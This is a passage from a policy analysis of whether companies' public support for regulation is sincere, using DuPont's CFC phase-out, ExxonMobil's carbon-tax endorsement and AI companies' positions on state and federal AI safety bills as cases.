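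DuPont changed its position again within three weeks in March 1988. On March 4 Heckert told US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

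| Date | DuPont's position | Science | Threat of US law | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Opposes limits, with a conditional promise to stop | A new theory | Bills in Congress and a dozen states | Early research |
| 1980 | Opposes wider limits | Forecast of 16% ozone loss, soon cut | EPA proposes an eventual ban | Candidates identified, then research stops |
| September 1986 | Supports worldwide limits | Ozone hole found, cause disputed | EPA officials say an 85% cut is needed to stop chlorine building up | Research resumes |
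| March 1988 | Will end production | Aircraft data link chlorine to the hole, and the panel reports wider losses | Proposals to go beyond the treaty | Leading candidate still needs years of safety tests |

### Profit, science and the threat of law

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont acted mainly for profit. By the mid-1980s the most common CFCs were bulk chemicals with thin margins. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals that few companies could make, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that voluntarily, so the market for substitutes depended on government action. But they would not resist very hard either, because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

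Producers could also profit before the substitutes arrived, since quotas would make CFCs scarce and raise their price. In August 1988 the EPA estimated that this could add $7.2 billion to their profits (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*). Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall and that fees to recover one would slow the development of alternatives. Congress still imposed a windfall tax in 1990.

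The profit motive explains why DuPont wanted a worldwide treaty, sought assurances that European producers would gain no advantage, and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years over the EPA's 10. It explains less well why DuPont fought the ban the EPA proposed in 1980. DuPont had just published a list of promising substitutes, and the ban might have created a market for them. One possible reason is that a ban in the United States alone would have left the rest of the world to European competitors. DuPont's scientists also considered the substitutes too toxic or too costly at the time.

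Profit also doesn't explain the timing in March 1988, because nothing is known to have changed in DuPont's laboratories or markets that month. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had chosen its direction in 1986 and that the panel's report only sped up the change. A manager at ICI, a British rival, also saw no major shift. But if DuPont had already decided to leave the business, it is odd that its chairman was arguing against deep cuts on March 4. He may have been trying to gain time for the substitutes.

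Science is the obvious explanation for the timing. "Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons", a chapter of Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), describes how two alarming claims from 1985, one about ozone loss over Antarctica and one about worldwide losses, were not resolved until after the treaty. Their resolution led to wider calls for a complete end to CFCs. DuPont gave a similar account of its own decision. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may well be true, but executives who had weighed the finances in 1986 had less need to discuss them in 1988. There is also no reason to doubt that some of them cared. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, told the *New York Times* that the decision "felt good" (quoted in Abbotts, *Making of the Ozone Hole*, 1990).

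But science alone can't explain why DuPont acted before others who had seen the same evidence. Falkner notes that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not require any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs kept defending the treaty as a reasonable compromise. Hoechst, the largest German producer, did not endorse a phase-out until December 1988. Science explains even less of DuPont's position in 1986, when the company itself said that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

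The threat of US law fits DuPont's change of position in 1986 better. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced a ban that their foreign competitors escaped. The threat continued despite the treaty talks. *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a reader's notes on an earlier chapter by Parson, mentions bills in 1987 for unilateral American cuts, with trade restrictions on countries that did not follow. Yet DuPont had resisted a proposed ban in 1980, so a legal threat was not enough by itself. The explanation that seems to fit the record best is that new evidence and the prospect of regulation determined when DuPont acted, and its commercial strength led it to act before its rivals.

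Some accounts overstate how certain DuPont was to profit because they assume that CFC substitutes were ready before the Montreal Protocol. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) disputes this assumption. It compares research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. A summary of an earlier version reports that, after the treaty, patents on substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group.

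Reporting from the time supports her. In March 1988 DuPont was relying on the compound 134a, which it did not expect to clear safety tests for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Another promising compound, meant for the electronics industry, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was betting that it could develop new products before its competitors did. It still had a commercial motive, but this plan was riskier than selling products it already had.

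### How going first can bring about a strict rule

Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called DuPont's 1988 announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) uses an economic model to show why a company might want to send a regulator such a signal. He asks why a firm would do more than the law requires and then welcome a stricter law, and mentions DuPont as an example.

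The model has two firms and two technologies, a cheap dirty one and a more expensive clean one. Firm 1 can always use the clean technology at a lower cost than Firm 2. Events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the clean technology is cheap or costly. Both firms know the answer, but the government does not.
2. Firm 1 decides whether to adopt the clean technology before any law requires it. Firm 2 stays with the dirty one, because it has nothing to gain from a strict rule.
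3. The firms compete for one period.
4. The government, which has seen Firm 1's choice, revises its estimate of the cost and decides whether to make the clean technology compulsory.
5. The firms compete for a second period.

Firm 1 can bring about the rule only if three conditions hold. First, Firm 1 profits from the rule even when the clean technology is costly, because the rule hurts Firm 2 more. Second, the rule benefits society only if the technology is cheap. Third, the government is initially pessimistic enough about the cost that it would not otherwise act.

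Suppose the dirty technology costs nothing per unit. The clean one costs Firm 1 either nothing or one eighth of the highest price any customer would pay, and Firm 2's cost is higher than Firm 1's by a quarter of that price. Denicolò's equations then give the following profits per period, scaled so that each firm earns 100 when both use the dirty technology.

| Situation | Firm 1, if clean is cheap | Firm 1, if clean is costly | Firm 2, if clean is cheap | Firm 2, if clean is costly |
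|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only Firm 1 clean | 100 | 56 | 100 | 127 |
| Both clean, by law | 156 | 127 | 25 | 14 |

Firm 1 gains from the law whether the clean technology is cheap or costly, since 156 and 127 are both more than 100, so its assurances that costs are low are uninformative. Early adoption is more informative. If the technology is cheap, Firm 1 gives up nothing in the first period and gains 56 in the second. If it is costly, Firm 1 gives up 44 to gain only 27. When the two periods matter equally, Firm 1 goes clean early only if the technology is cheap. The government can then infer the cost from Firm 1's choice, and it imposes the law.

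The signal becomes less reliable as the second period counts for more, perhaps because it lasts longer. Once it counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the first, Firm 1 has reason to bluff. If it counts three times as much, for example, Firm 1 could gain 80 by giving up 44. Suppose also that each unit made with the dirty technology does harm worth a fifth of the highest price, and that the government initially thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the clean technology is cheap. A rule would be worthwhile only if the government came to believe the chance was at least about one in three.

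If Firm 1 always bluffed when its costs were high, the government would learn nothing from early adoption and would not impose a rule. In the equilibrium that Denicolò considers most reasonable, a high-cost firm bluffs about two thirds of the time, and the government responds to early adoption with a rule about 55% of the time. Early adoption is then only about 1.5 times as likely when compliance is cheap as when it is expensive, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

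Firm 1 cares only about profit throughout. The government learns from the firm's behavior how much compliance costs, and when the signal is reliable, it can act on that information without knowing how much Firm 1 cares about the environment.

DuPont's case partly fits the model. Its scale and research budget gave it an advantage over smaller producers, and its estimate that substitutes would take five years strengthened the case for a phase-out. But the EPA was not really a pessimistic regulator, since it already wanted faster cuts than DuPont did. DuPont also announced its exit before it had a proven replacement for its main products, so the announcement was closer to a claim than to early adoption. Its spending was better evidence. Falkner reports that DuPont committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry.

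Denicolò contrasts his theory with one in which firms would prefer no new law and exceed the legal standard to prevent a stricter one. DuPont's position in 1986 resembles the second theory, since it accepted a treaty partly to avoid harsher rules at home. By 1991 its behavior was closer to Denicolò's model, because its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

### What DuPont did afterwards

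It is hard to say whether DuPont kept its promise of the 1970s, but the promise did not make the company act early. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only 14 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, once scientists had measured ozone loss as well as predicted it.

DuPont phased out CFCs sooner than it had predicted in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* quoted a spokeswoman that year as saying that the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the "end of the century" if it could develop nontoxic substitutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that DuPont had moved the date forward to 1996 after scientists found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. The company then chose the end of 1994, a year before the legal deadline. Supermarket News reported that it extended production to the end of 1995 only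 because the Clinton administration asked it to. By then DuPont had invested over $500 million in alternatives and had expected customers to stop needing CFCs. The extra year is therefore weak evidence against DuPont, but its eventual exit is also weak evidence in its favor because the law required it by then. Hoechst, which endorsed a phase-out later than DuPont, stopped production in 1994.

DuPont was less accommodating about rules for its new products. These included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage the ozone layer but much less than CFCs do. DuPont hoped to use them to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs in 1990, the company told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. It argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers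 on CFCs longer. This was a serious argument, since a delay could have put more chlorine into the atmosphere, but it also protected DuPont's plans for HCFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging ones.

These two responses show the difference between a sincere motive and a reliable one. A motive is sincere if the company wants the rule for the public benefit it cites, and reliable if it will keep the company behind the rule for as long as an observer needs to depend on it. DuPont's hope of selling substitutes was a reliable reason to support a ban on CFCs, even if it wasn't a noble one, because every year of investment gave the company more to lose if the ban failed. The same motive made DuPont an unreliable supporter of limits on HCFCs. An observer in 1988 who thought DuPont was purely self-interested could have predicted both responses,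 while one who thought it had converted to environmentalism would probably have failed to predict the second.

Even a reliable profit motive can weaken if the expected profits do not arrive. Electronics manufacturers were the customers for the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, but they did not wait for its substitute. They switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and world consumption of their main CFC solvent fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. DuPont kept to its phase-out, but by then it had spent heavily on other substitutes and the law was ending its option to keep making CFCs.

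DuPont had the same interest in phasing out later coolants. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family that includes 134a, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Two decades after the Montreal Protocol, DuPont was backing a phase-out of HFCs too, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. A DuPont manager explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". In 2015 DuPont spun off its coolant business as Chemours, which invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours executives met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to ask for help promoting those coolants and holding off more environmentally friendly ones.

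## ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax

Philip Morris and DuPont backed rules that governments later adopted. In 2009, ExxonMobil (Exxon), the largest US oil producer, endorsed a federal tax on carbon emissions, but Congress has never passed one. Observers therefore can't check how the company would have behaved under the tax. They can only compare its endorsement with its other conduct and with what one of its lobbyists told someone posing as a recruiter in 2021.

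### From a speech to a donation

The two main ways for a government to put a price on carbon dioxide are a carbon tax and cap-and-trade. Under a carbon tax, the government charges emitters a set amount per ton, and the quantity of emissions adjusts. Under cap-and-trade, it limits the quantity, issues permits up to that limit and lets emitters trade them, so the price varies. In January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama took office, Democratic leaders in Congress and the major oil companies other than ExxonMobil preferred cap-and-trade.

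Exxon's chief executive, Tillerson, preferred a carbon tax to cap-and-trade. In a speech in Washington, he called the tax "a more direct, a more transparent and a more effective approach" (Tillerson, 2009, *Exxon Mobil CEO Advocates Carbon Tax*). He argued that cap-and-trade would need a new market and more officials, while the government could collect a tax under the existing tax code. He wanted the tax to be revenue neutral, meaning that cuts in other taxes would offset it.

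Some people doubted him at once. Daniel Weiss of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the call "could be a ploy" because few observers thought Congress would pass such a tax, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Home Earth Security (2009). Exxon repeated the comparison that October in a press release, *Global Energy Solutions Require New Technology & Free Markets, Says Tillerson* (2009). By then the House had narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill, which never reached a vote in the Senate. Spending on climate lobbying by all sides peaked in 2009 at $362 million, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018). *The Climate Lobby* (Brulle, 2018) cites interviews in which policymakers named lobbying as a major reason for the bill's defeat.

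In 2013, after cap-and-trade had failed, Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". He argued that technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a good deal. The quotation appears in *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism arm. Exxon's spokesman did not mention Tillerson's statement when he told Oil and Gas Investor in 2018 that the company had supported a revenue-neutral carbon price for a decade.

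Exxon also declined to back actual bills. Its lobbyists refused to support one in 2015, according to *ExxonMobil’s Support for a Carbon Tax is a Sham*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Brian Schatz had their own bill, which Whitehouse (2016) told the Senate was the revenue-neutral fee that oil companies claimed to want. In August 2016, the two senators wrote to Exxon that they had seen "no meaningful evidence" of its support and that no top executive had shown any interest in meeting them about it (Vaidyanathan, *Senate Dems question Exxon’s climate cred*, 2016).

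In 2017 ExxonMobil became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which two former Republican secretaries of state had set up to promote a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to the public as dividends. In October 2018 it promised $500,000 a year for two years to the council's advocacy arm, Americans for Carbon Dividends, as Laursen reported in *ExxonMobil Is Giving $1 Million to Conservative Carbon Tax Campaigners* (2018). The group wanted a tax that started at $40 a ton and rose. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil throws $1mn into carbon tax push* describes the donation as an oil company's first major contribution to the campaign. A senior executive at BP sent the news to colleagues under the subject line *What are our plans in light of this?* (Streett and Morrell, 2018).

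Critics at Oil Change International called it a fig leaf and objected that the plan would end Exxon's legal liability and weaken other climate policies. The donation was a sunk cost, and it came to less than 1% of the more than $119 million Exxon spent on federal lobbying between 2011 and 2021. A company could easily have afforded it without wanting the tax.

### Lobbying and investment

Exxon's website claimed, "Without exception, the company's lobbying efforts are aligned with its publicly available positions". In the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), Democratic staff tested this claim against federal lobbying reports. They counted one "instance" each time a company or an outside firm it had hired listed a bill in a quarterly report. They found 3,292 instances for Exxon between 2011 and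 2021, of which 18 concerned carbon-pricing bills and 74 concerned bills to repeal the company's own tax breaks.

The count is a rough measure of effort. A report that lists a bill may reflect one phone call or three months of work. It also doesn't show which side the company took, so some of the 18 instances could have been opposition. The number also depends on how many carbon-pricing bills legislators introduced. Still, a company that badly wanted the tax would probably have mentioned it more than twice a year.

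Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, made a wider comparison of words and conduct at four oil companies from 2009 to 2020. They used three measures:

- *Discourse.* They counted 39 keywords, such as "climate" and "low-carbon", in annual reports and adjusted for the length of each report.
- *Strategy.* They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, of which 14 covered pledges and disclosure and 11 covered actions. A company received +1 for a step toward clean energy, −1 for a step away from it and 0 if its reports gave no evidence.
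- *Investment.* They tracked spending, earnings, production, reserves and sales in oil and gas, along with spending on clean energy.

The companies' use of climate-related terms increased more than their pledges or actions did. BP's mentions of terms in the climate change category rose from 22 to 326 over the period. Pledges also increased, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but in most years all four companies' actions lagged behind their pledges. Exxon's and Chevron's total scores for actions never rose above zero. Exxon generated no clean electricity in the years the study covered. BP had the most clean generating capacity, but only about as much as two large gas-fired power plants.

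The table sets the study's investment figures beside the committee's lobbying counts.

| Company | Lobbying instances on carbon-pricing bills, 2011–2021 | Low-carbon share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Net-zero pledge by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | 18 of 3,292 (0.55%) | 0.22% | No |
| Chevron | 8 of 1,861 (0.4%) | 0.23% | No |
| Shell | 4 of 904 (0.4%) | 1.33% | Yes |
| BP | 3 of 956 (0.3%) | 2.3% | Yes |

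Exxon put the smallest share of its spending into low-carbon energy but lobbied on carbon pricing more often than the other companies. A company's support for a carbon price is therefore not a good guide to its investment in clean energy, or vice versa.

Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing were well-founded. Their figures strongly support this as a judgment on claims to be moving away from oil and gas, but the data have gaps. No company published its clean energy spending in a consistent form, so the shares come from an outside database. Exxon mostly published short summary reports, which inflated its keyword scores. It was the only one of the four whose oil and gas production fell steadily, a decline that Li and colleagues attribute to the market.

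The study can't establish why the companies behaved this way. It scored support for carbon pricing as one of 14 pledges, and it describes explaining the differences between the American and European companies as beyond its scope, though it suggests stricter European policies and differences in management as possible causes. A company that sincerely wanted a carbon tax might also have kept investing in oil until the tax arrived, since the tax is meant to make such investments less profitable. Exxon's low clean energy spending is therefore nearly as likely if it wanted the tax as if it never did.

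One of the 25 indicators is more directly relevant. It tracks whether a company includes an assumed carbon price when it decides which projects to fund, as a company that expects a carbon price can do. According to Li and colleagues, Exxon did not do this continuously until 2017, eight years after Tillerson's speech. That suggests the company didn't expect the tax soon, whatever it thought of the idea.

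In *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing* (2021), Exxon's next chief executive, Woods, wrote that the company had spent $10 billion on lower-emission energy over two decades, would invest another $3 billion by 2025, and had cut emissions from its operations by 11% since 2016. The $10 billion covers a longer period and a broader range of work than the 0.22%, so the two figures don't conflict.

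### Opposition through trade associations

A company can endorse a policy while funding a trade association that opposes it, and each member can point out that it doesn't control the association. AI companies also belong to trade associations.

The clearest example comes from Shell, which gave money to the Western States Petroleum Association while the association was campaigning against a carbon tax on Washington State's 2018 ballot. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), by the House Oversight Committee Democrats and Senate Budget Committee, includes an internal email about this that congressional staff obtained. In it, a Shell media manager wrote that the company had hoped to keep its "status as a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. That became impossible once the public learned that Shell's money was going directly to the opposing campaign.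 The email also mentions a widespread belief inside Shell that the measure was flawed. Shell may have sincerely disliked this particular tax, but it hid its opposition instead of explaining it.

Exxon's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), endorsed carbon pricing in March 2021. API's president credited Exxon with helping to persuade it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. Yet committee staff found that API had reported no lobbying on any carbon-pricing bill in the previous decade. In September 2021, API and more than 130 other groups wrote to senators to oppose a fee on methane, a potent greenhouse gas that leaks from gas wells and pipelines. DeSmog, a site critical of the industry, pointed out that these groups were opposing a price on emissions months after the industry had endorsed one.

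The two positions were easier to reconcile than DeSmog implied. In the letter, API objected that the fee would fall only on oil and gas facilities, whereas the tax it had endorsed would cover the whole economy. It also called the proposed rate of $1,800 per ton of methane punitive. Methane traps roughly 30 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century, so that rate equals about $60 per ton of carbon dioxide, which is moderately higher than the Climate Leadership Council's starting price. Exxon told ABC 17 News that it still advocated methane regulations and an economy-wide carbon price (*Big Oil is going all-out to fight climate rules*). But if Exxon had enough influence to change API's position on carbon pricing, it can't easily deny responsibility for API's campaign against the methane fee.

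The campaign continued after that. Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode US Climate Policy* (2025) reports that a federal methane fee was repealed in 2025, the same year that AXPC, another oil and gas association, lobbied on federal methane rules.

### The McCoy recording

In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed posed as recruitment consultants and spoke over Zoom to Keith McCoy, a senior director in Exxon's Washington office. They published the recording on June 30. McCoy called the carbon tax an "advocacy tool" and said that "Nobody is going to propose a tax on all Americans". He explained that backing the tax gave Exxon an answer when people asked what the company supported. He agreed when a reporter asked whether the tax was basically never going to happen. He also described weekly calls to Senator Joe Manchin's office as part of an effort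 to strip climate measures and tax increases out of President Biden's infrastructure plan.

McCoy had reason to be more candid with a recruiter than in public, but he may also have exaggerated his own cunning to impress. He attributed his remark about the tax to "the cynical side of me". House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the full unedited video so that people could judge his comments in context. Exxon said that he had played no part in developing its policy positions. If so, his comments are weak evidence of why executives backed the tax in 2009, though they are still good evidence of how the company's lobbyists used it. His forecast that the tax would fail proves little by itself, because someone who wanted the tax could have made the same forecast.

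Woods said he was "deeply apologetic", Energy Voice reported, and called the comments "disturbing and inaccurate". McCoy also apologized and withdrew his comments, according to The Week's *ExxonMobil lobbyist caught on camera*. Woods insisted that a carbon price was essential to reaching net-zero emissions, but added that a tax faced some resistance and that Exxon was discussing other ways to put a uniform cost on carbon.

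Hart Energy noted that the Climate Leadership Council at first stood by Exxon and then reversed itself. On August 6 it suspended the company from both the council and Americans for Carbon Dividends. Exxon called this "disappointing and counterproductive" and said it would keep working for carbon pricing, according to Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group that had also helped found the council, welcomed the decision (WRI, 2021). Exxon lost some credibility through the suspension, but only because an outsider had secretly recorded an employee.

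### Discounting support by a rule's chance of passing

The problem McCoy described applies to endorsements in general. A rule burdens a company only if it takes effect, so a company risks almost nothing by supporting one that is unlikely to pass.

If a rule has a chance *p* of passing with a company's support and would cost the company *C*, the expected cost of that support is at most *p × C*, because the support can't have raised the chance of passage by more than *p*. Suppose a tax would cost an oil company $1 billion, and a reputation for supporting climate policy is worth $20 million to it. If the tax has a 1% chance of passing with the company's endorsement, the endorsement has an expected cost of at most $10 million, so the company will endorse a tax it doesn't want. If the chance is 30%, and the endorsement accounts for five percentage points of that, the expected cost is $50 million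 and the company won't endorse the tax.

Companies value their reputations differently, so endorsements won't perfectly separate those that want the tax from those that don't. Suppose that 90% of companies that want the tax endorse it whether or not it has a real chance of passing. Among those that don't want it, 80% endorse it when it is hopeless and 20% when it has a real chance. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is then about 1.1 when the tax is hopeless and 4.5 when it has a real chance. Before treating an endorsement as a costly signal, an observer should therefore multiply the rule's cost by how likely the company then thought it was to pass.

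The carbon tax Exxon supported usually had little chance of passing. In March 2013 the Senate voted 58 to 41 against an amendment to return all revenue from any carbon fee to the public, according to Salon's *ExxonMobil claims it supports a carbon tax* (2016). In 2016 the House passed a nonbinding resolution against carbon taxes. Philip Morris, by contrast, kept supporting its FDA bill when Congress was about to pass it.

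Endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing is as easy as signing an undemanding pledge, so Exxon's silence on the Whitehouse-Schatz bill suggests that it disliked the bill or feared being held to its word later. A company can also help keep *p* low by funding an association that fights the rule or by staying out of a vote on it. Exxon took no part in the fight over the 2016 House resolution.

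### Whether Exxon preferred a tax to other rules

Some observers thought Exxon was sincere. In 2016 the Tax Policy Center's *Exxon, Yes Exxon, Backs a Carbon Tax* acknowledged that the company's support had been passive, but its author suspected that "the firm means what it says". Exxon produces a lot of natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal, so a tax would shift demand from coal to one of Exxon's main products. A tax would also spread the cost of climate policy over every industry that emits carbon.

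Exxon has given much the same reasons for years. In *Why ExxonMobil supports carbon pricing*, the company argues that existing regulations already impose a high price on carbon but hide it from the public, and that an open price would cut emissions at a lower cost. Woods defended the company's record along these lines after the recording came out, telling Congress that it was not surprising that Exxon supported some climate policies and opposed others (*Testimony of Darren W. Woods*, 2021). Even McCoy's remarks partly support this account, because a company that fears many separate regulations has good reason to prefer a single tax. He complained that without one large climate bill, the government would regulate leases, pipelines and drilling separately, which he called "death by 1,000 cuts".

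But Exxon may have preferred no rule to a tax. MasterResource, a free-market blog that opposes carbon taxes, described Tillerson's 2009 speech as support for a lesser evil that helped Exxon fight cap-and-trade. Unearthed, on the opposite side of the debate, reached a similar conclusion. The best evidence for their view is Tillerson's statement in 2013. Once cap-and-trade was no longer a threat, he didn't want a carbon tax either, at least for the time being. If Exxon preferred a tax to regulation, but no new rule to either, that would explain its endorsement in 2009, its retreat in 2013 and its reluctance to back bills. It would also mean that its executives need not have lied about preferring a tax to the alternatives.

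The chance of a tax briefly rose in September 2021, when Senate Democrats considered one to help pay for a large spending bill. Energy Connects' *Democrats Prep Carbon Tax Option to Pay for Spending Bill* reported that industry supporters generally wanted a tax to replace existing greenhouse gas regulations, and that Democrats were unlikely to offer this trade. Another issue of the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported that API repeated that it favored carbon pricing but did not say whether it would support a tax in the bill. S&P Global (2021) reported that Exxon was still calling for a carbon price that December. Exxon's support had outlasted the scandal, but senators could not safely have assumed that it extended to a tax without regulatory relief.

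## How AI companies divided over the same state and federal bills

Congress never passed the carbon tax that ExxonMobil endorsed, so the endorsement was never tested. AI companies have left a better record, because between 2024 and 2026 they had to respond to the same few bills, some of which became law. When companies with similar products disagree about the same bill, an observer can rule out some explanations that would fit any one company's position alone.

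### The bills

- *California's SB 1047 (2024).* Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.
- *California's SB 53 (2025).* Newsom signed this milder successor a year later. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they need not hire auditors.
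- *New York's RAISE Act (2025).* Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state dropped an audit requirement during months of talks in which industry had heavy influence.
- *Federal preemption (2025).* The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. After another attempt failed in December, President Trump ordered his administration to identify state laws to challenge. Axios' *AI+ Government* expected the California and New York laws to be among the first targets.
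- *Illinois's SB 315 (2026).* Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws and adds an annual third-party audit from 2028, which Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, calls a first for a state AI law.
- *The Massachusetts proposal (2026).* In July the state Senate put AI rules into an economic development bill. They include an annual audit and, at least every 120 days, an independent evaluation of how dangerous a developer's models are. The House version has no such rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators had not agreed by early December and that the session ends on January 5, 2027.

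Federal preemption may return in a different form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

### What each company said

Unlabeled entries in the table are positions that the company or one of its leaders took directly. "Association" means that only a group representing the company took the position. Many entries up to 2025 come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

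| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Opposed unless amended | Registered "concerns" and lobbied against it | None known | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk |
| SB 53 | No stance on the bill, but asked the state not to add its own rules | Supported | Association: opposed unless amended | Association: opposed unless amended. After passage, mild praise | None known | None known |
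| RAISE Act | Sought California's terms | Criticized by its policy chief, then welcomed when signed | Association: opposed | Association: opposed | Association: opposed | None known |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Backed a Senate framework. Its lobbyists reportedly sought the moratorium | None known |
| SB 315 | Supported | Supported | Association: opposed | Association: opposed | None known | None known |
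| Massachusetts | Opposed | Supported | Opposed, according to press reports | Association: opposed | None known | None known |

Some companies' positions are open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but OpenAI wrote to Newsom during the debate to warn that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. Some observers count that letter as opposition. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium but has also said that the federal government is best placed to set frontier safety rules. Those views are compatible if the company objects only to displacing state laws before a federal standard exists.

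The entries marked "association" are the least reliable. TechNet, a technology trade association, asked for changes to SB 53 and told Illinois legislators that SB 315 would make private auditors decide "highly subjective" questions. Yet TechNet has announced both Anthropic and OpenAI as members. Attributing its views to every member would imply that the two companies opposed a law they had testified for. The same mistake is possible with Google and Meta. When NBC News asked Google, Meta and xAI about SB 315, none replied immediately, according to an excerpt on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

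Associations also reuse their arguments. In June 2026 the CCIA (2026), a trade association that represents Google and Meta, asked Pritzker to veto SB 315 because no recognized standards or certified auditors existed. Four weeks later, it joined SIIA, a software association, in sending Massachusetts a nearly identical letter (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They added that the burden would fall hardest on small businesses and startups, although the audit applied only to large frontier developers. The letters are good evidence that some members dislike mandatory audits, but little evidence of what any one company thinks of either bill.

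The same companies also divided over the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm for regulation because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all lobbied to soften the Act before it passed.

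### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of SB 315. Their disagreement over Massachusetts legislation a few months later is more informative, because it shows how much outside scrutiny each company was willing to accept.

In Illinois the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. A vague framework leaves little to check. The NYU center gives the example of a company that writes that it "may also solicit external expert input", a promise it can hardly break. In Massachusetts, evaluators would also examine the models themselves. Under the text in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the process would work as follows:

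1. The developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and updates it at least every 180 days. The report must give enough reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.
2. Within 30 days of each report, and at least every 120 days, the developer engages an independent evaluator. The evaluator gets access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents.
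3. The evaluator assesses each type of catastrophic risk, considers how far the models could automate AI research, and notes any disagreement with the company's report.
4. The evaluator publishes its findings, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering them.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect the public.

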